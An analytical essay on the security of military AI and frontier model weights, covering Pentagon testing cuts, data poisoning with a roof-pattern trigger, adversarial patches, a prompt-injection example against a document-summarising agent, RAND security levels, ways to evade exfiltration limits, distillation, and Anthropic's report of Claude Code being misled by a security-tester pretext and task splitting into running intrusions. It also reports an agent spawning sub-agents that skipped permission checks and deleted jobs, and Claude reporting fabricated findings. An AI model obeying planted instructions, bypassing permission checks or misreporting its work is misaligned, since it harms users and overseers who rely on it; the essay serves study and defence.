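Much of that checking falls to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees how the services test weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), gave officials seven days to send dismissal notices to everyone without one of the 30 posts. Hegseth expected the reorganization to save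 $300 million a year and make the armed forces more lethal and efficient, according to Military Times (2026).

The number of weapons programmes the office oversees has also fallen, from 265 to 173, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) based on the GAO's findings. Even so, there are nearly six programmes for each civilian post, up from about two.

The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in unfamiliar fields. A halt to one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff told the GAO that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They have an interest in saying so, and the GAO's summary does not identify a weapon that failed as a result, although a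 later audit is unlikely to show a flaw that nobody documented.

The gap is widest in fast-track programmes, which aim to produce a usable prototype or deploy proven technology within five years. In February 2026 the office had only 15 of the roughly 110 fast-track programmes on its list, and its staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid legally required tests.

### What a trained model adds

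The test teams of 2012 to 2017 mostly exploited passwords, settings and ordinary code, which AI-enabled systems also have. A trained model adds four more weaknesses. Suppose an army has a drone whose model recognises tanks from the air.

A model can pass an army's tests even if an enemy has poisoned its training data. For example, the enemy could add photographs of tanks with a certain pattern on the roof, labelled as lorries, so that the model learns to classify anything with that pattern as a lorry. If the army then tests the model on 10,000 new pictures and none of them contains the pattern, the model passes because the poisoning doesn't affect its score. In a war, the enemy could paint the pattern on its tanks so that the model mistakes them for lorries.

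An attacker can create an adversarial input without access to the training images by searching for a pattern that makes the trained model misclassify what is in a picture. The attacker can then print that pattern on, for example, the netting over a tank. A soldier looking at the same picture might still see a tank.

Finding a pattern that fools a model is much easier with a copy of the model, so the capture of one drone can endanger others that use the same model. If a drone comes down intact, enemy engineers may be able to extract its model and test thousands of patterns on it. Hutchins and colleagues argued that defenders can learn from every failed attack, but they never see the failures in these tests. Encrypting the model helps, but the drone has to decrypt it to use it. An enemy could also steal the model from its developer.

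Attackers can manipulate AI agents that read text by hiding instructions in it. For example, if an intelligence unit uses an agent to summarise captured documents, the enemy could leave behind a supply report with a sentence telling the agent to omit a particular bridge. A language model receives its user's orders and the documents as the same kind of text, so it may follow the enemy's instruction instead. The printed signs that Burbano and colleagues used against drones worked in a similar way. An officer who reads the original report can catch the omission if the agent only writes summaries, but may not have time to if the agent can also send orders.

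### The drone trade-off

Pilots steer many small attack drones by radio. An enemy can jam the radio link or sometimes take it over, so armies want drones that can navigate and follow a target by themselves. Some drones instead trail a long fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but limits their range.

| How the drone steers | What the enemy can attack | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot using radio | The radio link | Control wherever there is jamming |
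| Pilot using fibre-optic cable | The cable and the pilot's position | Range and freedom of movement |
| Onboard AI | The model, its sensors and its updates | The chance to call the drone off, if it has no link |

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones a day. If operators steer them by radio, jamming stops 60 and 40 reach their targets. If onboard AI steers them, 20 fail because of the model's ordinary mistakes and 80 reach their targets. Onboard AI looks twice as good, but every drone has the same model, so once the enemy finds a pattern that fools it, almost none get through.

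The result then depends on how quickly the army can update the model. If the enemy finds a new pattern every 30 days and the army needs ten days to retrain the model and load it onto the drones, an average of 53 drones a day get through. If the army needs 20 days, the average falls to 27, which is worse than radio.

Fast updates are therefore valuable, but they leave less time for checking, and an intruder who tampers with an update can reach the whole fleet at once. The window-cleaning robot that accepted unsigned test data had this kind of weakness. An army can reduce the danger by having each drone check each update's digital signature and by giving different groups of drones different models, though several models take more work to retrain.

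A drone that loses its radio link often crashes or misses, but one whose AI model has been fooled may attack a different target. Nobody can stop that attack if the drone has no radio link.

### Why DARPA started SABER

It is uncertain how well poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft would work in a war. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says on its *SABER* page that researchers had mostly tested these attacks in simulations or controlled physical settings. Nobody had demonstrated them under operational conditions, so the agency judged the real risks "largely unknown". Dust, distance and a bad camera angle could stop a printed adversarial patch from working, but they could also make the model less accurate even without an attack.

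SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to create a team that attacks AI-enabled military systems the way an enemy would. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that there was no well-developed way to assess AI-enabled systems already on the battlefield. He was particularly interested in combined attacks. An enemy might, for instance, jam a drone's link and then show its camera a misleading pattern.

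According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the test machines include a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The testers have to consider several sensors together, which earlier studies of driverless cars rarely did. They will also receive different amounts of information about the machines, to measure how much it helps them. The results could settle part of the 2018 argument between the programme offices and the testers. Guarding the model is a good defence if an attack works only with a full copy of it, but if the attack works nearly as well without one, the army has to make the model itself harder to fool.

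Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems, an arms manufacturer, received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. The project covers machines that could be in service within one to three years, so some may reach troops before testing is finished. No SABER test results are publicly known.

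### The Army's battlefield network

There is more public evidence about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's new system for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The technology company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Eight weeks later, Anduril said, it had a prototype working in a field test.

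On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no record of what they did. An enemy who got in might therefore go unnoticed for a long time. The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 possible flaws that still needed assessment. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli complaining of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

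Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army said it had mitigated several of the problems, and Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of the process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities.

This defence has some merit. Prototypes are expected to have faults, and Chiulli's job was to find them before the Army relied on the system. A count of 200 possible flaws is also weak evidence by itself, because many may be harmless. But missing access controls and activity records are basic faults, and the 2018 audit had described similar ones. None of the published findings concerned the AI. If any user's account gave access to everything, an enemy could have used one without needing an adversarial pattern to fool the AI.

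The Army has since changed how it checks the software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports from an exercise in the Mojave Desert that security teams now scan applications continuously, and that each one gets a code scan and a risk assessment before use. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and isolated it automatically. In the older tests, people often ignored such warnings. Some soldiers at the exercise temporarily lost parts of the system because of connection problems. Others, still learning to use their tablets, kept whiteboard maps as a backup, which was also a sensible precaution against hackers.

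These are the Army's own accounts, given to reporters it had invited. The GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that Army evaluators praised the system's progress at an event in January and February 2026 but left a review of its vulnerabilities to future events. Army Cyber Command has run its own assessments alongside the tests, but their results are not public.

DefenseScoop (2026) reports that in June the Army chose Anduril to lead the part of NGC2 that supplies data to all the applications, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of the 2032 fiscal year, when a flaw in it would affect many more soldiers.

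### Old networks and new agents

NGC2's security problems were examined while it was new. By contrast, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is in charge of defending the Pentagon's networks, said in September 2026 that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades. *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) reports his view that AI makes this more dangerous because defenders used to concentrate on the most serious flaws, but attackers can now use AI to combine several minor ones into a serious attack.

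A network with 20 minor flaws has 190 possible pairs of flaws and 1,140 possible groups of three. Most of these combinations are useless to an attacker, and few human attackers would have the patience to try them all. An AI agent can try far more of them, so a defender can no longer assume that a flaw is safe to leave unfixed because it does little damage by itself.

Besides the offensive agents that The Intercept described, the Army wants defensive agents. Those in Project Griffin would read data from Army network sensors and act against intruders faster than human analysts can. According to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), administrators must be able to set how confident an agent has to be before it acts, stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and reverse commands already given. The system must also keep a full record of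 every action.

Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned that the agents could give intruders another way in. If an enemy attacks vulnerable agents that are "roaming around" the network, he said, "now we're exposed". An agent that can disconnect computers needs powerful permissions, and an intruder can influence the data it reads. An intruder might hide instructions in that data, or make harmless activity look like an attack so that the agent shuts off something the Army needs.

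Stanton gave the example of an infantryman under fire whose radio depends on the network. An agent that changes a setting nobody understands could cut him off. An undo button can restore the setting, but by then he may have missed the message he needed. Stanton suggested testing such changes first on a digital copy of the network, and said he would not allow an agent on his network if its operators did not know what it was doing.

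### The 30-day rule

In January 2026 Hegseth signed a strategy for the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, to use AI much faster (Department of War, 2026). The department is to arrange deliveries from AI companies so that it can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth made this a primary criterion for future purchases. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". He also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law.

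Supporters think that an army with last year's models will lose to one with this year's. A speaker quoted in *Army leaders*, a U.S. Army article about NGC2, said the biggest risk to national defence was "not moving fast enough". The Zero Energy results give this view some support, because a defender who had practised only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have badly misjudged what its successor could do.

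In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed, but object that the Pentagon has not built up the staff and facilities to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly. A general-purpose model does many tasks and changes often, so a single test before deployment is not enough. In May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most highly classified networks to eight. If each supplier released four models a year, evaluators would have a new one to test every 11 days.

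They also argue that rushed testing can defeat its own purpose, because troops who don't know when a model fails may stop using it. An officer may also trust a model too much if it gives a confident answer with precise coordinates.

According to the 2018 audit, one programme was supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months. A new model may change far more than a fix does. Thirty days is long enough for the short security tests that most weapons received at the time of the audit, but longer tests generally find more flaws.

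On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which calls for giving national security staff the most advanced models "without delay". The one-month deployment deadline that Kane and Chaudhry attribute to the memorandum comes from Hegseth's strategy, not the memorandum's public text. Trump also gave the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods, so Kane and Chaudhry are only partly right to complain that the memorandum makes no office responsible for ensuring that the models are reliable. The testing methods were due on 3 October, nearly nine months after Hegseth had asked for deployment within 30 days.

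The memorandum also requires safeguards to prevent any company or enemy from disabling an AI system that troops depend on, or from significantly altering it without the government's approval. These safeguards would limit what an intruder at an AI company could do to the military's copy of a model, but they might also delay an urgent repair.

### Maven and the Iran campaign

The US campaign against Iran in 2026 is the largest public example of a frontier model being used in a war. According to Kane and Chaudhry, who cite the *Washington Post*, the command responsible for the Middle East used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

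Whether people can check the model's work depends a good deal on how many of them there are and how much time each one has. If an officer needs ten minutes to check each target, checking 1,000 targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, takes 167 hours of work. That requires 21 people on eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters can provide. Checking 5,000 targets a day, a rate that Kane and Chaudhry take from a book about Project Maven, would require more than 100 people.

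Suppose that 2 per cent of the proposed targets are wrong and the officers catch nine in ten of those errors. Of the first day's 1,000 targets, 20 would be wrong and the officers would miss two. If an enemy doubled the error rate with poisoned data or altered images, the officers would miss four, and they might not notice the change among a thousand proposals.

The campaign's totals include targets and strikes but not mistakes, so they cannot be used to judge whether the model was tested enough. Supporters of speed can still fairly cite the campaign as proof that a model can keep up with a war. Kane and Chaudhry say its pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

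The critics' case is strongest for targeting, where a mistake can kill people before anyone corrects it, and much weaker for office work. The same strategy gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff, many of whom will use them to draft letters. A month of testing may be plenty for that, but the 30-day rule is the same for office work and targeting.

### What outsiders cannot see

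The GAO's 2018 audit named none of the weapons it discussed, and its diagrams showed fictitious ones. The Pentagon reviewed the text before publication, and Congress was to hear the details in a classified briefing. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for his memorandum. Either annex could tighten the testing rules or make exceptions to them.

Keeping test findings secret makes sense because an enemy could use a list of unfixed flaws. But secrecy makes it hard for programme offices to warn each other, as the GAO noted in 2018, so a flaw that testers find in one weapon may remain in another.

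It also distorts what the public hears. Chiulli's memo was leaked, while the more encouraging account of NGC2 came from an exercise to which the Army had invited reporters. Neither is a random sample of the Army's security. China and Russia publish no comparable audits of their weapons, so the public evidence of weak security is mostly about American weapons and cannot establish whether they are less secure than Chinese or Russian ones.

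## Reviews of how well AI developers protect their models from theft

The American armed forces buy their frontier models from private companies, so an enemy could try to steal a model from its developer instead of from the Pentagon's networks. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the American research institute RAND, is the usual standard for judging how hard that would be.

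Thieves have a strong motive, because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens with a trained model. By early 2024, the weights of models from Meta and the French company Mistral had leaked online, and neither company could get them back.

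### The five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to access a model's weights. For each method, the experts scored how likely attackers at five levels of capability were to succeed against an ordinary technology company. Nevo and colleagues generally assign a defence to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method it guards against.

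| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Regular updates, a second login factor, a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
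| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in the priority attackers give an operation. The leading state groups can run more than a hundred ordinary operations a year, but they put their full resources into only a handful.

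RAND also asks for more independent layers of security against stronger attackers, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. For example, if a criminal gang gets past any one layer one time in five and a state's hackers do so three times in five, two layers stop the gang 96 per cent of the time but the state only 64 per cent. Stopping the state 98 per cent of the time takes eight layers. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent. If one administrator holds the keys to five of the eight layers, an attacker who bribes that person has only three left to get past.

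In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into a standard AI data centres could follow.

### Ways to reach the weights

Outside hackers can use an unpatched flaw, a stolen password or a zero-day, and the flaw can be on a machine the company doesn't own. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of one of Anthropic's models. Hackers who break into an AI company still have to take further steps to reach its model weights.

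Almost all of RAND's experts worried about insiders. A spy can bribe or threaten an employee, or apply for a job. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that people with false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more of them.

People can get around a company's own defences through its suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. For about two weeks the key also worked for Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and that nobody took any model weights.

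Physical attacks can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and Constantin reports that a bug was found in an OpenAI meeting room. RAND also lists an armed break-in and a military takeover, which seem less far-fetched at a data centre in a country whose government wants the model than at an office in San Francisco.

Spending more to defend one of these routes does not protect the others. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for criminals and lone insiders but feasible for state hackers, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have practised defending against those eight.

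### The December 2026 assessments

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that the worry is about the models themselves, not customers' conversations or personal details.

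Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the story. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had told the same newspaper that it treated protecting its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance".

Anthropic's objection is fair, since an outsider can miss a defence that the company keeps quiet about. But an outsider can just as easily miss a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. Anthropic had already agreed with its critics on the main point. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of a 186-page company document, explains that Anthropic's protections cover cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with chains of new zero-days. Anthropic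 added that no frontier developer met the higher standard of protecting against those attackers too.

That exclusion may also explain the words "just below". RAND's SL3 includes protection against employees who turn against their company, and Anthropic does not promise to stop sophisticated insiders.

Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the *Financial Times* that neither was fully at SL3 and that this was "well below what you need" against a state like China. Earlier reviewers reached similar conclusions. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had found weak security at some of the top developers after meeting their staff. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most developers between SL2 and SL3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies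 at about SL3. This agreement is weaker evidence because outside reviewers depend heavily on what companies publish and what their staff are willing to tell them.

The teams that tested American weapons used the better method of attacking them. RAND recommends the same for AI companies, starting with an elite outside team at SL3 and adding repeated attempts to extract the weights at SL4. A published result from one such attempt would be more useful than another rating.

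### Thefts that nobody notices

No frontier developer has announced that a state stole its weights, but this is weak reassurance because a thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. If two thefts had succeeded and victims noticed one theft in five, there would be a 64 per cent chance that neither had been noticed.

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most long-running intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Estimates that count only detected attacks will therefore be too low, especially for the most capable attackers.

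An accident at Anthropic shows how much detection can depend on visible damage. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and the company's automated monitoring covered none of them. Staff found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs, which someone copying model weights would have no need to do.

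Undetected theft also makes it hard to know whether the security levels provide the protection they are meant to. A reviewer can confirm that a company has a separate network or requires two people to approve access. But to learn whether those measures stop a state, the reviewer would have to know how often states had tried and failed, and only the states know that. RAND's experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Given this disagreement, SL4 and SL5 are best understood as informed guesses.

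### What the developers say about themselves

Anthropic has published the most detail about specific controls. Its August document lists ten, including two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, a block on all programs except those on an approved list, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. The public version omits caveats on six of them and does not identify which six.

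OpenAI and Meta have taken visible steps against spies. Constantin, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. A retired head of the NSA sits on its board. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures make eavesdropping harder, but outsiders can learn little from them about who can copy the weights. In its 2025 safety framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically and commercially practical, which gives the company considerable discretion over how much protection to provide.

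Google DeepMind's framework from the same year uses RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that could seriously help with a cyber-attack, SL3 for those that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could automate it. These are targets for the whole industry, so they do not show which level Google has reached. Elon Musk's company xAI said in 2025 that its security could stop a motivated thief without state backing, which is roughly a claim to SL3.

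Moonshot AI and several other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. RAND excludes such models from its framework because there is no point in securing weights that anyone can download. These companies also have unreleased models and training methods to protect, but they have said much less about how they do so.

These statements can't be used to rank the companies, because Google describes a goal, xAI describes an outcome, and OpenAI and Meta describe a set of entry points. Anthropic may also look worse because it is open about its gaps, while a competitor with the same gaps may not disclose them.

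### Limits on outgoing data

Frontier models are so large that a thief needs time to copy one. A developer can lengthen that time by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights:

*time to copy = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate*

A model with 1.4 trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2.8 terabytes, or 22.4 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy it overnight, in about six hours. At 1 megabit a second, copying it would take about 259 days.

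A patient attacker might accept 259 days, but waiting has risks. The security team may notice the traffic, and the developer may replace the model and delete the old weights before the copy is complete. Attackers can also shorten the wait. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. If the limit applies to each machine separately, a thief can send parts of the file through several machines at once. The table assumes that defenders have a 2 per cent chance of noticing on any given day:

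| How the thief copies the weights | Time needed | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 gigabit a second | 6 hours | 99% |
| At 1 megabit a second | 259 days | 0.5% |
| The same, with weights compressed to a quarter | 65 days | 27% |
| The same, compressed and through ten machines | 6.5 days | 88% |

The limit is very useful in the second row but nearly useless in the last, so developers have to apply it to all the machines combined and watch for many small streams going to the same place. Ten streams might also be easier to notice than one, which the table doesn't account for.

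An insider can avoid the wait. An administrator who can change the limit could raise it for one night. Someone with access to the machines could plug in a portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second and copy the whole model in 47 minutes. RAND therefore wants the SL4 limit built into hardware, where an administrator's password cannot change it, and wants guards to keep devices away from the machines.

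RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them both ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they had different kinds of work in mind. Sending text takes little bandwidth. If a token takes four bytes and each customer receives 50 tokens a second, a limit of 1 megabit a second leaves room for 625 customers at once, which may be enough for a single copy of the model. A million simultaneous customers would need 1.6 gigabits a second, so a single limit on an entire service that popular would have to be high enough that the weights could be stolen in a few hours. The limit makes sense when it applies separately to each group of machines that runs one copy.

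Such a limit is harder to apply to research. Engineers move whole models between data centres, and at 1 megabit a second each transfer would take them 259 days, as long as it would take an attacker. They need a faster channel, and an attacker will look for that channel first.

### Taking abilities without the weights

In distillation, an attacker opens many accounts, asks the original model a large number of questions and records its replies. The attacker then trains a second model until it gives a high probability to the words that the first one wrote. A limit on outgoing data does not prevent this, and an export control on weights would not apply, because the attacker takes only the answers that the service normally sends to customers.

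In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued a joint warning about distillation. Anthropic has linked 151 million exchanges with its models to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. If each exchange contained a thousand tokens, the total would be 151 billion. That is a very large amount for teaching an existing model new skills but a small one for training a frontier model from scratch, which takes trillions of tokens.

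The figure needs some caution because Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in stricter rules. A count of exchanges also does not show how many Alibaba used for training, since programmers at a large technology company could produce millions just by using the model to write code.

Researchers disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), in which Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's, but more careful tests showed that the models had mostly learned its style and had improved little on tasks not covered by the training data.

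The Chinese developer DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025 by training a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of its own larger model, R1. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

Differences in method could explain these conflicting results. DeepSeek had R1's written reasoning, so the smaller model could learn how to work through a problem, while Gudibande and colleagues had mostly finished answers. DeepSeek also started from a stronger model and tested it on the kind of problem it had been trained on. Distillation probably works best for a company that already has a good model and has access to the original model's written reasoning.

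Anthropic's defences rest on the same idea. It gives customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of all of it. For Claude Fable 5, it also has a smaller model shorten many of the remarks Fable makes between tool uses. To measure the effect, Anthropic trained models on transcripts with and without these defences. According to the blogger's summary, the defences clearly reduced what the trained models gained in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. This is also evidence that unprotected transcripts transfer some hacking ability. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

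RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how many requests one customer can make, but an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. With 5,000 accounts each making 1,000 requests a day, an attacker could complete 151 million exchanges in about a month. A much lower limit would turn away ordinary business customers. Checking customers' identities helps more, but Anthropic acknowledges that each legitimate-looking route a developer closes makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

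### Theft by staff

In the clearest court case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Starting in May 2022, Ding had copied material about Google's AI chips and the software that runs large numbers of them. He pasted it into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. He was also founding an AI company in China while still at Google. Google did not find out until December 2023.

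Ding took more than two thousand pages but no model, so none of the measures that make weights slow to copy would have hindered him. If those pages came to 5 megabytes, they would pass through a limit of 1 megabit per second in 40 seconds.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapted RAND's security levels to algorithmic insights and found 44 ways to steal them. Some insights fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, and an employee who changes jobs takes them along without stealing a file. They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that few people know the whole of any important method. For the two highest levels, they expect isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

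A stolen training method is less immediately dangerous than a stolen model because the thief still needs money, chips and months to train a model with it. But the method can remain useful for several generations of models, while stolen weights start to go out of date as soon as the next model appears.

### What stronger security costs

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. Mehta reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could slow the development of new models. If 400 researchers each lost one hour of an eight-hour day to extra logins and approvals, their company would lose the equivalent of 50 researchers' work.

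RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said that the number had to fall to the low tens, and others said that so large a cut was neither possible nor necessary. Such a cut would disrupt research much less if researchers could run and adjust a model through software that never gives them the file. RAND recommends such software from SL3 upwards, and it seems to offer the best trade-off of the measures on the list because it limits what dishonest employees can do while letting the rest work.

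Vetting and secrecy have other drawbacks. A company that rejects applicants because of their foreign ties loses some good researchers. Compartmentalizing information makes it harder for employees to notice a danger in a colleague's project, and for outside evaluators to examine a model properly. These losses would weaken safety checks, so a developer could make its models harder to steal while understanding them less well.

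If China matches the hacking ability of American models within a year, as most of the assessments CSIS described expect, even perfect security against model theft would keep a given ability from China only for months. That delay could still give defenders time to fix their software, and security would matter for longer if the leading companies widened their lead.

Each developer has too little reason to pay for these protections by itself. The theft of a model would mostly harm other people, and a company that slows its research alone may fall behind its competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to". A law would hold American competitors to the same requirements, but it would not bind Chinese ones. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes obligations for developers that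 train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would cover large companies but exempt small ones, which can also hold dangerous model weights.

Rosen wants the government to share classified assessments of the threat and lend its expertise. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* goes further and argues for a public-private partnership, because SL5 might take five years of research and very large investments. RAND also expected SL5 to need help from the national security agencies. The case for help is strongest at that level, since only governments have long experience of both carrying out and defending against the kind of operations SL5 is meant to stop. Government help also carries a risk, because an agency that helps guard the most capable hacking models may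 want to use them.

Companies could not comply with a law requiring them to reach SL5 immediately, but they could comply with one requiring SL3 in full, because RAND designed SL3 around measures that companies could already buy or build. That requirement would also cover the insiders whom Anthropic now partly excludes. To enforce it, an inspector would need access to the company's systems, which the assessors in December did not have.

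## Incident reports of intrusions run by AI

Attackers can use an AI model without stealing it, by opening an account with its developer or stealing a customer's key. Developers sometimes catch them, and the developers' reports are the main public record of how criminals and spies use AI. The model mostly gave advice and wrote code in older cases, but in newer ones it has also carried out much of the intrusion.

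### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

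The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

People chose the targets. Claude then mapped each network, looked for weaknesses, and wrote and tested exploits. A person had to approve the break-in itself, the use of stolen passwords to go further into the network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours trying to get in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and sorting what it found, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review.

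Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. That percentage depends heavily on what is counted. Measured by working time, people contributed only about 3 to 5 per cent in the two examples, but Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, so it may have missed work that the group did elsewhere. The times are more informative than the percentage. If a four-hour run needs ten minutes of a person's attention, one person can keep about 25 runs going at once. Murphy and Stone think a shortage of skilled people has limited attacks, and this would greatly loosen that limit.

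Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a bigger obstacle for spies than for thieves. An agent can test a password by trying to log in, but judging whether a document is secret requires someone who knows the subject.

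### What the sceptics said

Some security researchers doubted the account when it came out. Anthropic had named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. The attackers relied mostly on freely available testing tools, many of which were already automated, and failed against most of their targets. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic benefits from an account that presents its model as very capable and its security team as able to catch spies.

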